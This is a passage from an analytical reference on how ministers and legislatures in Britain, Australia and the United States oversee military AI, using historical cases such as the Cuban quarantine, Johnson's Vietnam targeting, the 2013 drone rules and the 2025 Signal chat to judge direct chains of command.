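Ministers therefore don't normally approve even the riskiest systems. The rating also measures residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. A drone that hunts launchers might start out as a severe risk. If its designers add a recall signal and confine it to an empty valley, the assessors might rate the remaining risk as major, and the proposal would go to a committee instead of the Second Permanent Secretary. This is sensible if the safeguards work, but if the assessors are too optimistic about them, the proposal can be approved at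 too low a level.

Under the policy, AI that helps to apply force deserves special attention but isn't automatically referred to a minister. Each major organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who checks that its projects follow the rules. According to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, all of them have now done so. The organisations' executive boards must send the Second Permanent Secretary an annual statement with auditable evidence. Operators must withdraw any system that behaves unacceptably in use until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

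These steps are meant to reassure defence ministers, "and thereby" Parliament. Staff report to a board, the board reports to a senior civil servant, the civil servant advises the minister, and the minister tells Parliament. A bad test result could be made to sound less alarming at each stage without anyone lying. In 2024 the ministry also described the policy as an "aiming point", because many of the tools for applying it did not yet exist.

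The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that it can be "difficult or impossible" to explain how a machine-learning system reached an individual decision, and relies on testing its overall performance. This is a problem for anyone who wants ministers to explain what a system did. A minister could tell Parliament how often the system had been wrong in trials, who had accepted that error rate and whether the operators had kept within the limits, but might be unable to explain why it attacked a particular bus. That account would still be worth having, although the passengers' families would probably disagree.

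### The Lords committee and the government's reply

A House of Lords committee spent most of 2023 studying AI in weapons and published *Proceed with Caution* in December. The UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI* summarises the committee's main conclusions, including that Parliament should have a larger role in decisions about autonomous weapons. According to Computer Weekly, the committee thought Parliament could oversee these weapons only if it had enough information, looked ahead instead of reacting, and was willing to hold ministers to account.

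*The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (UK Government, 2024) agreed with most of the committee's principles but resisted several of its practical requests. Ministers refused the committee's request for a working definition of autonomous weapons because campaigners might use an official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning some of them. This may be good diplomacy, but it makes scrutiny harder, because a minister cannot tell an MP how many autonomous weapons Britain owns without accepting some definition of the term.

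The committee also asked for annual figures on military AI spending. The UK Government replied that AI is usually one component of a larger programme, so its cost is hard to separate, and that the ministry was looking for ways to report the spending better. The difficulty is reasonable, but it leaves Parliament without one of its oldest methods of control, tracking how the government spends money.

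The committee was more successful with the ministry's AI Ethics Advisory Panel, a group of officials and outside experts. It asked the ministry to publish the panel's membership and minutes, and ministers agreed. The public can now read minutes such as the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). The panel's independence is harder to judge because, at the time of the government's reply, its chair was the Second Permanent Secretary, who under the 2024 policy also approves the riskiest projects and receives the annual statements.

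Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024) records a defence minister, the Earl of Minto, answering peers in person on the committee's report that April. But the Lords can't dismiss a minister, and they were debating a policy. Britain has yet to show how well a minister would explain a particular strike in which AI had killed the wrong people.

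### Australia's Accountable Officers

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires an identifiable official, called the Accountable Officer, to be accountable for what each AI-enabled function does. The policy dates from 2025, and the department released it in March 2026, according to Cyber Daily's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026).

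The Accountable Officer changes as the system moves from research to purchase to service. At each handover, the outgoing officer must document the system's risks and limitations, accept them, and explain them to the successor. If a drone's sensors fail in dust, the official who bought it should have told the official who put it into service, and investigators should be able to find out whether they did. Officers may delegate authority down the chain of command, but they must record the delegation, and they stay accountable. Everyone else remains accountable for their own contribution.

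This does much to solve the problem of testers who don't report the faults they find, but less to make ministers answerable. The policy lists the parliamentary committees and other bodies that oversee Defence, but sets no level of risk at which a minister must approve a system. It gives a capability manager or a design authority as examples of an Accountable Officer. A minister could blame that officer after a bad strike, much as Howard blamed Lewis.

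A civilian scandal shows why Australians might want ministers more closely involved. From 2015 the government used an automated scheme, Robodebt, to compare welfare recipients' reported earnings with averages of their annual income, and demanded repayment from hundreds of thousands of people. Departmental lawyers had warned in 2014 that this use of averages did not fit the law, but the government did not concede the point in court until 2019. In 2023 a royal commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask an obvious question about the scheme's legality. Morrison rejected the finding.

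Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, cite Robodebt as automated decision-making that caused large-scale harm without adequate legal control. They warn that an inquiry into a mistaken military strike might be unable to establish who authorised it, under which orders and on what data. They propose a register that would automatically log each Accountable Officer and each delegation. They are promoting their own architecture and list testing it in practice among their open questions. But the gap they describe is real, because a written delegation shows who held authority and may not show which version of the software that person approved.

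### American statutes and the defence bill

In the United States, the Defense Secretary doesn't sit in Congress, and legislators can't remove him with a no-confidence vote. They can impeach him, but they mostly rely on statutes, funding and hearings.

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the President to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and to end the operation after 60 days, or 90 in some cases, unless Congress authorises it. Presidents have often read it narrowly. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya didn't count as "hostilities", partly because Americans faced little risk of casualties. That argument would apply even more strongly to a campaign fought by uncrewed weapons. Another statute, section 130f of Title 10, requires the Defense Secretary to notify the armed services committees within 48 hours of a lethal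 operation outside a declared theatre of active armed conflict.

Congress has also legislated on autonomous weapons through the annual defence acts. The act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The act for 2025 requires yearly reports through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon has approved and deployed. The act for 2026 also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers under the directive. These laws keep Congress informed, but none of them requires it to approve a weapon.

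Legislators have been nearly as cautious about nuclear weapons. A bill introduced in 2023 would have barred spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. In the 2025 act, Congress instead stated a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions.

The directive itself sets the approval levels for other weapons. Under its 2023 version, two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development, and a similar group must approve them again before the forces use them. The under secretaries are Senate-confirmed civilians, so their approval is closer to political approval than that of the British committees. But the Deputy Secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need, and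 the department can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress.

The Pentagon may already have updated the directive. The White House memorandum set an early September deadline for the update, and in November Blycha and colleagues found no public evidence of whether the Pentagon had met it. The defence committees should have received notice of any change, but voters may not know which rules apply.

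Congress could settle some of this in the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version includes a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, which would affect who organises these weapons but wouldn't determine who may approve their use against people. The committee's text binds nobody until both chambers pass the same bill and the President signs it, or they override his veto.

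Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, has argued that Congress should set the limits on national security AI. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, he proposed that the defence and intelligence bills include the revised rules on autonomous weapons, the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, and money for independent testing.

Putting the directive into a statute would stop a defence secretary from quietly changing it, but would not guarantee compliance. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official writing alongside Nguyen, noted growing concern that parts of the Trump administration might not feel bound by Congress's rules.

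### One mistaken strike under three arrangements

A hypothetical British case shows why the rules for military AI matter. Drones are hunting missile launchers that threaten a British fleet. The software misidentifies a water tanker as a launcher, with 84% confidence, and a drone destroys it, killing nine people. The confidence threshold for firing had been lowered from 90% to 80%, and the drone would not have fired under the old one.

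| | Ordinary chain | Minister sets the threshold | Minister tasks the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose 80% | The task force commander | The Defence Secretary | The software, from the minister's instruction |
| Main records | Directives, legal advice, the commander's reasons, the software log | The minister's order, any written objection, the log | The typed instruction and the log |
| What the minister answers for personally | Approving the system and the rules of engagement | The threshold as well | The whole order, and the decision to leave out the staff |
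| What the minister only gives an account of | The commander's choice | How officers applied the threshold | How the software interpreted the instruction |
| Who else may face punishment | The commander | Officers who ignored the limits or hid a fault | Possibly nobody |

In the ordinary chain of command, the minister tells Parliament that a commander lowered the threshold within his authority and that investigators are examining why. This can sound evasive, but many people can help establish what happened. The lawyer has a note of the advice, and a staff officer may remember the discussion. If the commander was negligent, he can be punished under military law. The minister still has to explain why the rules let a commander make that choice alone.

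If the minister set the threshold, anyone reading the log can see that his change made the difference, because 84% lies between the new limit and the old one. The UK Government lists setting a system's parameters as one way people control AI weapons during use, so the minister has taken over part of that control. He might reply that his officers assured him 80% was safe. MPs would know whether that was true if an officer had objected in writing and received a direction. Without that document, he and the officers could blame one another, as Howard and Lewis did.

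A minister who typed "stop the launchers before they fire on the fleet" has the clearest political responsibility, as supporters of direct command would predict. But he also has the least to tell Parliament, because there was no commander's plan or legal advice, and nobody considered the 80% figure before the software adopted it. He might truthfully say that he never chose to attack a water tanker. Military law on negligence, which could have applied to the commander, doesn't normally apply to a minister, and the only detailed record is a log held by the department he runs.

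Having one obvious person to blame doesn't guarantee a good explanation. This view works best where the minister sets a few important limits, officers apply them, and both must put disagreements in writing. The ordinary chain of command produces more witnesses but lets ministers distance themselves from choices that were partly political.

### Secrecy and Deeks's double black box

Parliament or Congress can hold ministers to account for a strike only if it learns about the strike. British ministers have long refused to comment on special forces. In 2022 someone at the Ministry of Defence mistakenly sent out a list of thousands of Afghans who had applied to come to Britain. From September 2023 until July 2025 a court order barred anyone from revealing the leak or the order itself, while the government secretly brought some of those people to Britain. Ministers from both main parties knew.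 The order was meant to protect lives, but it also kept most MPs from asking about a policy that cost hundreds of millions of pounds.

The Lords committee said that ministers must not use secrecy to "sidestep accountability". The UK Government pointed to the closed briefings it had given the committee and replied that it would share suitable information about classified programmes through appropriate mechanisms, which would leave ministers to decide what was suitable.

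Ashley Deeks, an American law professor and former White House lawyer, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI adds to the problem. National security is already a black box, because classification hides what officials do from the public and from most legislators. The AI systems that officials use in secret are often a second black box inside it, because even the people who use them can't fully see how they reach their results.

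In an ordinary secret operation, the people involved know why they acted. A legislative committee with access to the classified information can ask an analyst why he thought a truck was a launcher. If a machine made the identification, the analyst may not know. Deeks has the same concern about executive officials. A lawyer or minister with every security clearance can still fail to find out whether a system is working lawfully, and will then be unable to give anyone else good reasons for what it does.

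Deeks wants to strengthen the usual checks before looking for new ones. Congress could pass a law modelled on the covert action statute, requiring the President to approve the riskiest uses of national security AI and report them to the relevant committees. Congress, inspectors general and government lawyers would also need more technical knowledge so that they could ask about training data and test results. Deeks also looks to others outside the usual system who have some knowledge of its workings, including technology companies, allied governments and whistleblowers.

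The statute seems the most useful of these proposals. It would record who made a decision and when, without making the decision public, and the President would find it harder to claim that an agency had acted alone. Its weakness is that someone must decide which uses count as risky. Officials who used loopholes in the reporting rules after 2001 could just as easily label a system low-risk. Committees briefed in secret also can't tell voters about a bad operation.

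The outside checks are less dependable. An ally can refuse to share intelligence with a system it distrusts, but it usually has reasons to stay on good terms. Anthropic raised its objections openly and the Pentagon blacklisted it, so other companies may keep quiet. A legislature could still use what suppliers know by requiring them to give a secure committee the known failure rates of their systems. This would provide a check without giving companies any say over operations.

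### Expertise and the pace of change

Critics also doubt that politicians know enough to set sensible limits. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue that defence officials led early efforts to regulate autonomous weapons with little help from scientists. They say one result is definitions that require "full autonomy" or something close to it, which exclude most of the systems armed forces use. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose extra oversight for any weapon or targeting-advice system that depends on machine learning and helps to decide on lethal force, even if a person approves each attack.

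Ministers could act on this concern about testing. A system trained on images of many climates can still fail in the tropics if its testers tried it only in Europe. A minister can ask where the trials took place without understanding neural networks, but somebody in the department needs to understand the answer. The Lords committee found that the Ministry of Defence paid AI specialists about half of what companies paid. The UK Government admitted that it might not be able to compete on pay and hoped that interesting work would attract people.

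A supplier can replace a model in an afternoon, while legislation takes months or years. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also describe systems whose performance declines after deployment or whose behaviour changes as they receive new information. The British policy commits the ministry to a review at least every two years, so a model could be replaced several times between reviews. A minister who approved one version may have to answer months later for a weapon that fired while running another.

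A law will go out of date more slowly if it doesn't mention particular technologies. It can instead set out who must approve a weapon, what records the forces must keep and when Parliament must be told about a failure. The minister's approval could also lapse automatically if a weapon's error rate rose. Suppose he accepts that one attack in 50 will be mistaken. If a new version made two mistaken attacks in 50 during trials, the forces would have to stop using it until he approved the higher rate in writing.

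This would still not help in a crisis, when a new version might be the only one that can recognise the enemy's latest decoys. The minister would then have to approve it on little evidence or leave troops with software that the enemy has learned to fool. He would also be relying on trials run by his own department, which raises the separate problem of whether auditors and inspectors could check the results.

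## Whether past direct channels strengthened or weakened control

Leaders bypassed the usual chain of command long before AI, using telephones, radio, private meetings and, most recently, a messaging app. Supporters of direct command would expect these channels to have strengthened civilian control of the armed forces. Defenders of intermediaries would expect them to have hidden who decided what. Both could be right about the same case, because a president can gain control over the armed forces while Congress loses the means to question him.

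### The Cuban quarantine

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and President Kennedy ordered a naval quarantine to stop further weapons shipments. He had distrusted military advice since the failed Bay of Pigs invasion the year before, so he ran the operation with a group of advisers called the Executive Committee. According to Pocalyko (1987), a naval officer who reviewed the crisis for its 25th anniversary, Kennedy made every decision to board a ship. *Use of Naval Force in Crises* (Bouchard, 1988) describes less even control, with the committee closely following the boardings and low-level reconnaissance flights but paying little attention to many other operations.

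Admirals George Anderson, who headed the Navy, and Robert Dennison, who commanded American forces in the Atlantic, lost much of their usual freedom. Kennedy gained time by having the Navy delay its first boardings so that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, could reconsider. On 27 October, after a missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, he also postponed air strikes on the missile batteries until Khrushchev answered his latest proposal.

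According to military aides' journals in the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), Kennedy telephoned the Pentagon on 23 October to forbid depth-charge attacks on Soviet submarines. After talking to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, he allowed practice charges, which are loud but unlikely to damage a submarine. On 27 October American ships dropped practice charges near the submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. Some of those aboard later said that the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing before others calmed him, though their accounts differ. Kennedy had set the rule on depth charges himself, but nobody in Washington or the Navy knew about the torpedo.

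Close control also hindered the Navy. Dennison recalled that White House calls clogged his radio circuits until he told the Washington stations to get off them. McNamara wanted Anderson to check that each ship had a Russian speaker, but Anderson had already ordered this and left it to Dennison. Bouchard found that the committee spent so long on operational details that it rarely planned beyond the next step, and it's unclear what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had not agreed on 28 October to remove the missiles.

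On 24 October McNamara questioned Anderson at the Navy's command centre, and Anderson ended the visit by suggesting that each of them return to his own office. Kennedy did not reappoint Anderson the following June and made him ambassador to Portugal instead. Manthorpe (2013), in *The Secretary and CNO on 23–24 October 1962*, notes that writers have blamed the quarrel, but Anderson and McNamara had also clashed over a fighter aircraft and a bill on military pay.

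Kennedy was publicly accountable for the quarantine but not for the whole settlement, because he had privately assured Khrushchev that American missiles would leave Turkey. Historians can now reconstruct most of this from the aides' journals, officials' handwritten notes and tapes that Kennedy secretly made of his meetings, but voters in the 1960s had none of these records.

### Johnson's bombing targets in Vietnam

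President Lyndon Johnson kept similarly close control over a much longer campaign, and reportedly boasted that the military couldn't bomb an outhouse without his approval. Operation Rolling Thunder, the bombing of North Vietnam, began in March 1965 and lasted three years and eight months. American pilots flew more than 350,000 combat sorties, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Commanders in the Pacific and the Joint Chiefs proposed targets, officials at the Pentagon and State Department reviewed them, and Johnson chose which ones to strike.

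President Lyndon Johnson chose many of the bombing targets in North Vietnam over lunch on Tuesdays. Notes held by the National Security Archive (1967) describe a two-hour meeting, sometimes held twice a week, at which much of American foreign policy was decided. The regular guests included the Secretaries of State and Defense and the national security adviser, but no serving officer until late 1967, when General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, began attending regularly. Before then, the Joint Chiefs could propose targets but were not regularly there to argue for them. Wheeler appears in the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting* for a luncheon the next year.

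Johnson wanted to keep China out of the war. China sent engineers and anti-aircraft gunners to North Vietnam but, unlike in Korea, never sent armies to fight the Americans. Nobody can say how much his control of targets contributed to this. He also restricted bombing in zones around Hanoi, Haiphong and the Chinese border, and those general limits might have achieved most of what he wanted even if he had not picked individual bridges and depots.

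Johnson's attention to target selection did not make the choices good. In a 1965 *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, McGeorge Bundy told Johnson that his advisers agreed target selection had lacked sophistication. They thought better analysis might find targets that would hurt North Vietnam more without killing more civilians. Johnson did sometimes ask useful questions. According to the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting*, General Wheeler proposed 500 strike sorties against supply routes, Johnson asked whether such a heavy effort was desirable, and McNamara recommended fewer. Eliot Cohen would probably approve of that exchange because Wheeler was there to answer.

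Congress knew that civilian leaders had restricted the bombing of North Vietnam, and when it held them to account, the result was more bombing. In August 1967 Senator John Stennis held hearings at which generals complained about the restrictions. The Senate Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee's *Air War Against North Vietnam* (1967) concluded that "overly restrictive controls" had "shackled the true potential of airpower". Johnson approved more targets as the hearings began, and the Pentagon's secret history, in *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 b*, covers the episode under the heading "Senator Stennis Forces an Escalation". McNamara left office in early 1968, and Johnson announced that March that he would not seek another term.

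The record is weakest for the early years, when Johnson set the pattern. According to the LBJ Presidential Library (2025), his aide Tom Johnson began taking regular notes only in July 1967, and these cover about 45 of the lunches. For a meeting scheduled to cover Rolling Thunder on 7 October 1965, the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* lists only the agenda and an entry in the President's diary as surviving records.

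An officer can be left with the blame when the record of what civilian leaders said is missing. In 1972 the Air Force removed General John Lavelle, who commanded its operations in Vietnam, for ordering strikes that the rules did not allow, and he retired at a lower rank. Decades later, researchers found tapes that the senators who questioned him in 1972 had never heard. On them, President Nixon told aides in February 1972 to read the rules broadly, and later worried that Lavelle was becoming a scapegoat. The tapes don't fully clear Lavelle, because some of his strikes came before that February and his units had filed false reports.

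### Drone strikes and the 2013 guidance

By 2012 journalists were reporting that President Obama personally approved many of the names on a list of suspected terrorists whom American drones might kill. Johnson's targets had mostly been places rather than individual people. In May 2013 Obama approved rules for strikes outside war zones, which a public White House summary described as a way to "formalize and strengthen" the existing process.

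The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) required many people to review a proposal to kill someone before a strike. The agency proposing the strike had to write a profile of the person that noted gaps and contradictions in the intelligence. Its lawyers checked that the person was a lawful target and consulted the Justice Department and the White House's national security lawyer. The National Counterterrorism Center wrote a separate assessment. Deputy heads of the main departments discussed the case, and then the department heads gave their views.

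If the department heads all agreed, the head of the agency could approve the target after making sure the President knew. The President decided when they disagreed and the agency still wanted to proceed, or when the target was an American. He also approved the overall plan for each campaign. The rules required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt, except in extraordinary circumstances. Field commanders had less discretion than in an ordinary war, but the President's involvement brought in more officials than it removed.

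The process also created a written record. White House staff had to send out each decision in writing. Within 48 hours of a strike, the agency had to report why the strike had met the criteria, how many fighters it had killed or wounded and what other damage it had done. Selected members of Congress received notice of each operation and an update on approved names at least every three months.

The public could not read the full rules until August 2016, when a lawsuit pressured the administration into releasing a redacted version. The President could still approve lawful strikes outside the rules, and the rules gave nobody a right to sue. A president's own rules also can't bind the next president. His successor replaced them with looser ones (White House, 2017), and President Biden issued his own in 2022, the *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*.

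In January 2015 an American strike near the Afghan-Pakistani border killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. American officials had not known they were there. Obama announced the deaths that April and took full responsibility, but the government named no official who had made a mistake. In 2016 the government estimated that 473 strikes outside war zones between 2009 and 2015 had killed between 64 and 116 civilians. Outside groups had counted many more, and without the strike reports they could not find out why the figures differed.

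### The Signal chat about Yemen

On 15 March 2025, American forces struck the Houthis, an armed group that controls much of Yemen. Senior officials had been discussing the strikes in a 19-member group on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The national security adviser, Michael Waltz, had added the editor of The Atlantic to the group by mistake. Two hours before the first strikes, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used his personal phone to send the group the types of aircraft and the times of launch and attack.

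The DoD Inspector General (2025) found that the normal chain of command kept working throughout. The commander of Central Command, which ran the operation, sent four secret emails to Hegseth's office and the acting Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Hegseth followed the strikes from a secure room at his home, with two aides and several approved ways to send the same details. The chat was convenient for him but less accurate than the official channel, because within about an hour the commander had sent new times that differed from those in Hegseth's message.

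The chat bypassed the security staff who protect the kind of information shared in it and the officials who preserve that information. It did not bypass any commander, since no strike order is known to have gone through it. Some messages were deleted automatically under settings a group member had chosen. Federal law required Hegseth to copy official messages to a government account within 20 days, but he did not. A Pentagon lawyer attributed this to Hegseth's heavy workload and travel.

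Hegseth declined an interview and would not give investigators direct access to his phone. He argued in a written statement that he had the authority to declassify the details. The DoD Inspector General agreed, but found that he had broken the department's rules on personal phones and unapproved apps. The White House had assembled a fuller copy of the chat among the country's most senior security officials, but the Pentagon would not hand it over because the department had not created it. Investigators therefore relied on the version in The Atlantic, which existed because Waltz had accidentally invited a journalist to the chat. News From The States reported that an official also told investigators that Hegseth had posted the same details in a second chat. Hegseth declined to provide information about that chat.

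The report's only recommendation concerned how Central Command marks its classified emails. A companion report recommended better training for senior officials. Just Security pointed out that the inquiry did not try to establish whether anyone had committed a crime. Waltz lost his post that spring, but Hegseth kept his.

### Nuclear weapons and the President's sole authority

Direct command is most complete with nuclear weapons. Under both the law and the command system, the American President alone can order their use, and neither Congress nor a court has to agree. Official doctrine encourages the President to consult the Defense Secretary and military commanders, but the historian Alex Wellerstein, who writes the blog Nuclear Secrecy, has found nothing to suggest that their advice is binding.

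A president who wants to launch nuclear weapons calls the Pentagon's war room and proves his identity with a code he carries. Officers there turn his decision into a short launch order with authentication and unlock codes. As Blair (2020) explains in *Loose Cannons*, they send it straight to the crews of submarines, bombers and land-based missiles, who compare the codes with their own sealed copies and carry out the order. Blair, a former missile officer, stresses that the designers built the system for fast use rather than to block it. The codes show only that an order came from the President, not that it is lawful or sane. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the Air Force later discharged him.

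Any of these people could refuse, but the system limits the effect of a refusal. A squadron of land-based missiles has five launch crews, and any two can launch all its missiles. Suppose that each crew independently has only a 50% chance of obeying. The chance that at least two obey is

1 − 0.5⁵ − 5 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.81

or about 81%. If the launch needed all five, it would be about 3%. The same people with the same consciences therefore provide very different protection under the two rules. On a submarine, several people must cooperate to launch, so a refusal there would count for more.

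The best-known attempt to add a check came in August 1974, during Nixon's last days in office, when Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the Joint Chiefs to consult him before acting on any unusual order from the White House. According to a New York Times report from that month, recounted by TIME, a Pentagon official said Schlesinger feared that Nixon or an aide might contact military units directly.

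Versions of the story differ over whom the officers were to consult, according to Pearls and Irritations, which also cites the historian Gil Troy's suspicion that Schlesinger leaked it himself. History News Network found no evidence beyond Schlesinger's remarks that Nixon or his staff planned to use the military to stay in power. Nobody has published a written order. The check probably would not have stopped a nuclear launch either, because the war room could have sent the launch order to the crews without consulting the Joint Chiefs.

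Troy still defends Schlesinger in The Daily Beast's *The Most Patriotic Act of Treason in American History*, calling his actions a "loyal act of disloyalty". General Mark Milley, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reportedly did something similar at the end of President Trump's first term. The Japan Times (2021) describes a book by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa in which Milley tells senior officers to involve him before acting on any order to attack. Milley later told senators that he was only reminding them of the established procedure. His position was weaker than Schlesinger's because the Chairman is outside the chain of command. In both cases unelected people may have protected the country from a dangerous president, but through private arrangements that Congress could neither approve nor inspect. Requiring a second official's consent by law would be slower in a crisis, but it would make public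 who had the power to block an order.

### Commitments to keep people in nuclear decisions

The United States, Britain and France jointly committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and China's President Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that people, not AI, should control such decisions. The Lima statement is not a treaty and provides for no inspections. Neither government appears to have publicly withdrawn it by late 2026, but Biden's successor could depart from it without anyone else's approval.

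The American statute is more durable. Congress's policy on AI and "positive human actions", in the defence act for 2025, has no expiry date, so it would normally stand until Congress changes it, though the act attaches no penalty to it. A Biden executive rule also forbade agencies to remove people from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's nuclear decision. That ban was in a framework issued alongside the national security memorandum on AI. Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026, and it isn't clear whether the ban survived.

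The Biden–Xi statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. If AI software displayed a warning that 200 missiles were approaching and the president had ten minutes to respond, a person would still make the decision, and both governments could claim to have kept their word.

### Direction of the channel or keeping of records

| Case | Who lost influence | What the leader gained | Who answered for it | What record survived |
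|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban quarantine, 1962 | The heads of the Navy and the Atlantic command | Time to bargain | Kennedy, except for the secret promise on Turkey; Anderson lost his post | Tapes, journals and notes, secret for years |
| Vietnam targets, 1965–68 | Field commanders, and the Joint Chiefs at the lunches | A limit on escalation | McNamara before the Senate, Johnson before voters | Patchy until July 1967 |
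| Drone strikes after 2013 | Field commanders | A common standard for each strike | Obama, in public, for the hostages' deaths | Written decisions and strike reports, mostly secret |
| Signal chat, 2025 | Security and records staff | Convenience | Waltz lost his post; Hegseth kept his | Partial official copy and a journalist's transcript |
| Nuclear launch | Everyone who might advise delay | Speed | Untested | None, because no president has used the present system |

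These cases only partly support the rule that direct channels help when they carry information up to a leader and do harm when they carry orders down. Defenders of mission command would like this rule because it lets a president watch but not interfere. It fits parts of the Vietnam case, where Johnson's questions to Wheeler seem more useful than his choice of individual targets. Cuba is a serious problem for the rule because Kennedy's most valuable interventions were orders to delay the boardings and hold back the air strikes, while McNamara's demand for information about Russian speakers mostly created extra work. In the Signal case, officials shared information with each other and no order is known to have gone with it, but the chat still made them harder to hold to account.

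Records better explain whether direct channels strengthened or weakened control. The Signal chat damaged accountability mainly because its messages disappeared, and without the missing tapes, Lavelle was left to answer for a policy that Nixon had encouraged. The drone rules improved accountability inside the government by forcing officials to write down their decisions and reasons. But a record helps only if somebody outside the channel can get it and act on it. Voters could not use Kennedy's tapes while they were secret. Stennis could question McNamara without complete notes of the Tuesday lunches because it was already well known that Johnson was choosing the targets. The inspector general established what Hegseth had sent but could not make anyone punish him.

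The direction of the channel still matters. Records let people judge a leader afterwards, but an order that skips a level removes someone who could have prevented a mistake. McNamara, for example, persuaded Kennedy to change his order on depth charges within hours.

This evidence has a bias that is hard to correct. Historians know about these channels because somebody kept notes, leaked information or accidentally added an outsider to a chat. The table can't include direct channels that left no trace, and the worst abuses may be among them. All the cases are also American, and US courts, newspapers and Congress exposed much of what happened.

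### What human channels cannot show about AI

Every one of these orders depended on people to carry it out. Dennison could push Washington off his radio circuits, and the officials reviewing a drone strike could ask for another day. The cases therefore can't show what happens when an instruction goes from a leader's screen to a weapon without anyone interpreting it.

Past leaders also had limited time. If Johnson's guests considered 20 targets in a two-hour lunch, they could spend six minutes on each. At that rate, a list of 1,000 targets from a modern targeting system would take them 100 hours. A president controlling such a system directly would have to approve rules or whole batches of targets. He could believe that he was choosing targets when he was mostly accepting the software's output.

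AI might leave a better record than Johnson's Tuesday lunches did, because software can log every query and setting. But historians have been able to check Kennedy's tapes against the journals and memories of people who were there. If one program proposes the target, passes on the order and writes the log, there may be no second account to check the log against.

The nearest precedent is probably the 2013 guidance, under which the president approved a plan and its conditions and usually left the choice of individual names to others. Even then, lawyers and officials from several departments read a profile of each person before anyone added that person to the list.

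## Whether today's direct reporting lines bypass accountable institutions

Since August 2025 the Pentagon has rearranged most of the offices that buy and manage its AI, and in October 2026 President Trump set up an AI task force that reports to him. Two offices can report to the same minister and leave very different evidence, so an organisation chart can't show whether these changes weaken accountable control.

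### A five-question test

The following test is this reference's own and doesn't come from any statute or doctrine.

1. Does a law or a published order set out the channel?
2. Does it leave a record that its users can't erase by themselves?
3. Does legal advice still reach the decision before it takes effect?
4. Can someone in the channel refuse, or make a superior repeat the order openly?
5. Does an oversight body see it, meaning an institution outside the chain of command that inspects it, such as a legislative committee, an auditor or an inspector general?

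President Obama's 2013 rules for drone strikes do fairly well on the five questions, apart from their early secrecy, while the 2025 Signal chat about Yemen fails at least the first two. The answers shouldn't be added into a score, because if a channel leaves no record, the other four answers can be impossible to check.

The purpose of a direct line also matters. In the missile depot case, a direct line for buying and fielding weapons lets a political appointee choose the drones and the software that recognises launchers, while one for ordering force lets a leader send those drones to the depot tonight. An appointee who only buys drones can't start a war with them, though a bad purchase can still kill people, because software that mistakes fuel trucks for launchers will do so whoever gives the order.

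The public evidence on all five American arrangements below concerns buying, fielding or policy. None of it shows a political leader using one of these offices to choose a target or task a weapon.

### The manager for unmanned systems

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created the post of autonomy czar on 29 June 2026, three weeks after senators proposed a robotics command, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon's New Drone Czar*. The post covers all uncrewed ground vehicles, all small uncrewed aircraft and almost all uncrewed vessels, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth creates autonomy czar to manage almost all drone efforts* (2026). It also covers counter-drone weapons and the software for autonomy and swarming. The military services keep the largest existing programmes.

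Hegseth's memo, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), has the manager report to the Deputy Secretary. Only the Deputy and the Secretary outrank the manager on purchases. As far as the law allows, the manager can direct the services' contracting staff, change their budget requests, set safety standards, decide when a system is ready for mass production and stop any system from reaching the troops.

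The manager can also take control of staff elsewhere in the Pentagon, but this power "does not extend to the operational employment of military forces". This limit is the best evidence that the reporting line is for buying weapons, not using them. The memo also includes an instruction to "operationalize" unmanned systems, but that probably means getting them into service.

The arrangement does well on the first and third questions. The Pentagon published the memo, and the department's General Counsel approves and supervises the manager's lawyers. Those lawyers therefore don't depend on the manager for their jobs and can say so if they think a contract is illegal.

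It is harder for the services to refuse. Their civilian heads sit on a board that advises the manager, so they can object to a purchase. But the Deputy Secretary, who is the manager's boss, chairs that board and settles budget disputes. A service that loses the argument must carry out the manager's instructions to the extent the law permits.

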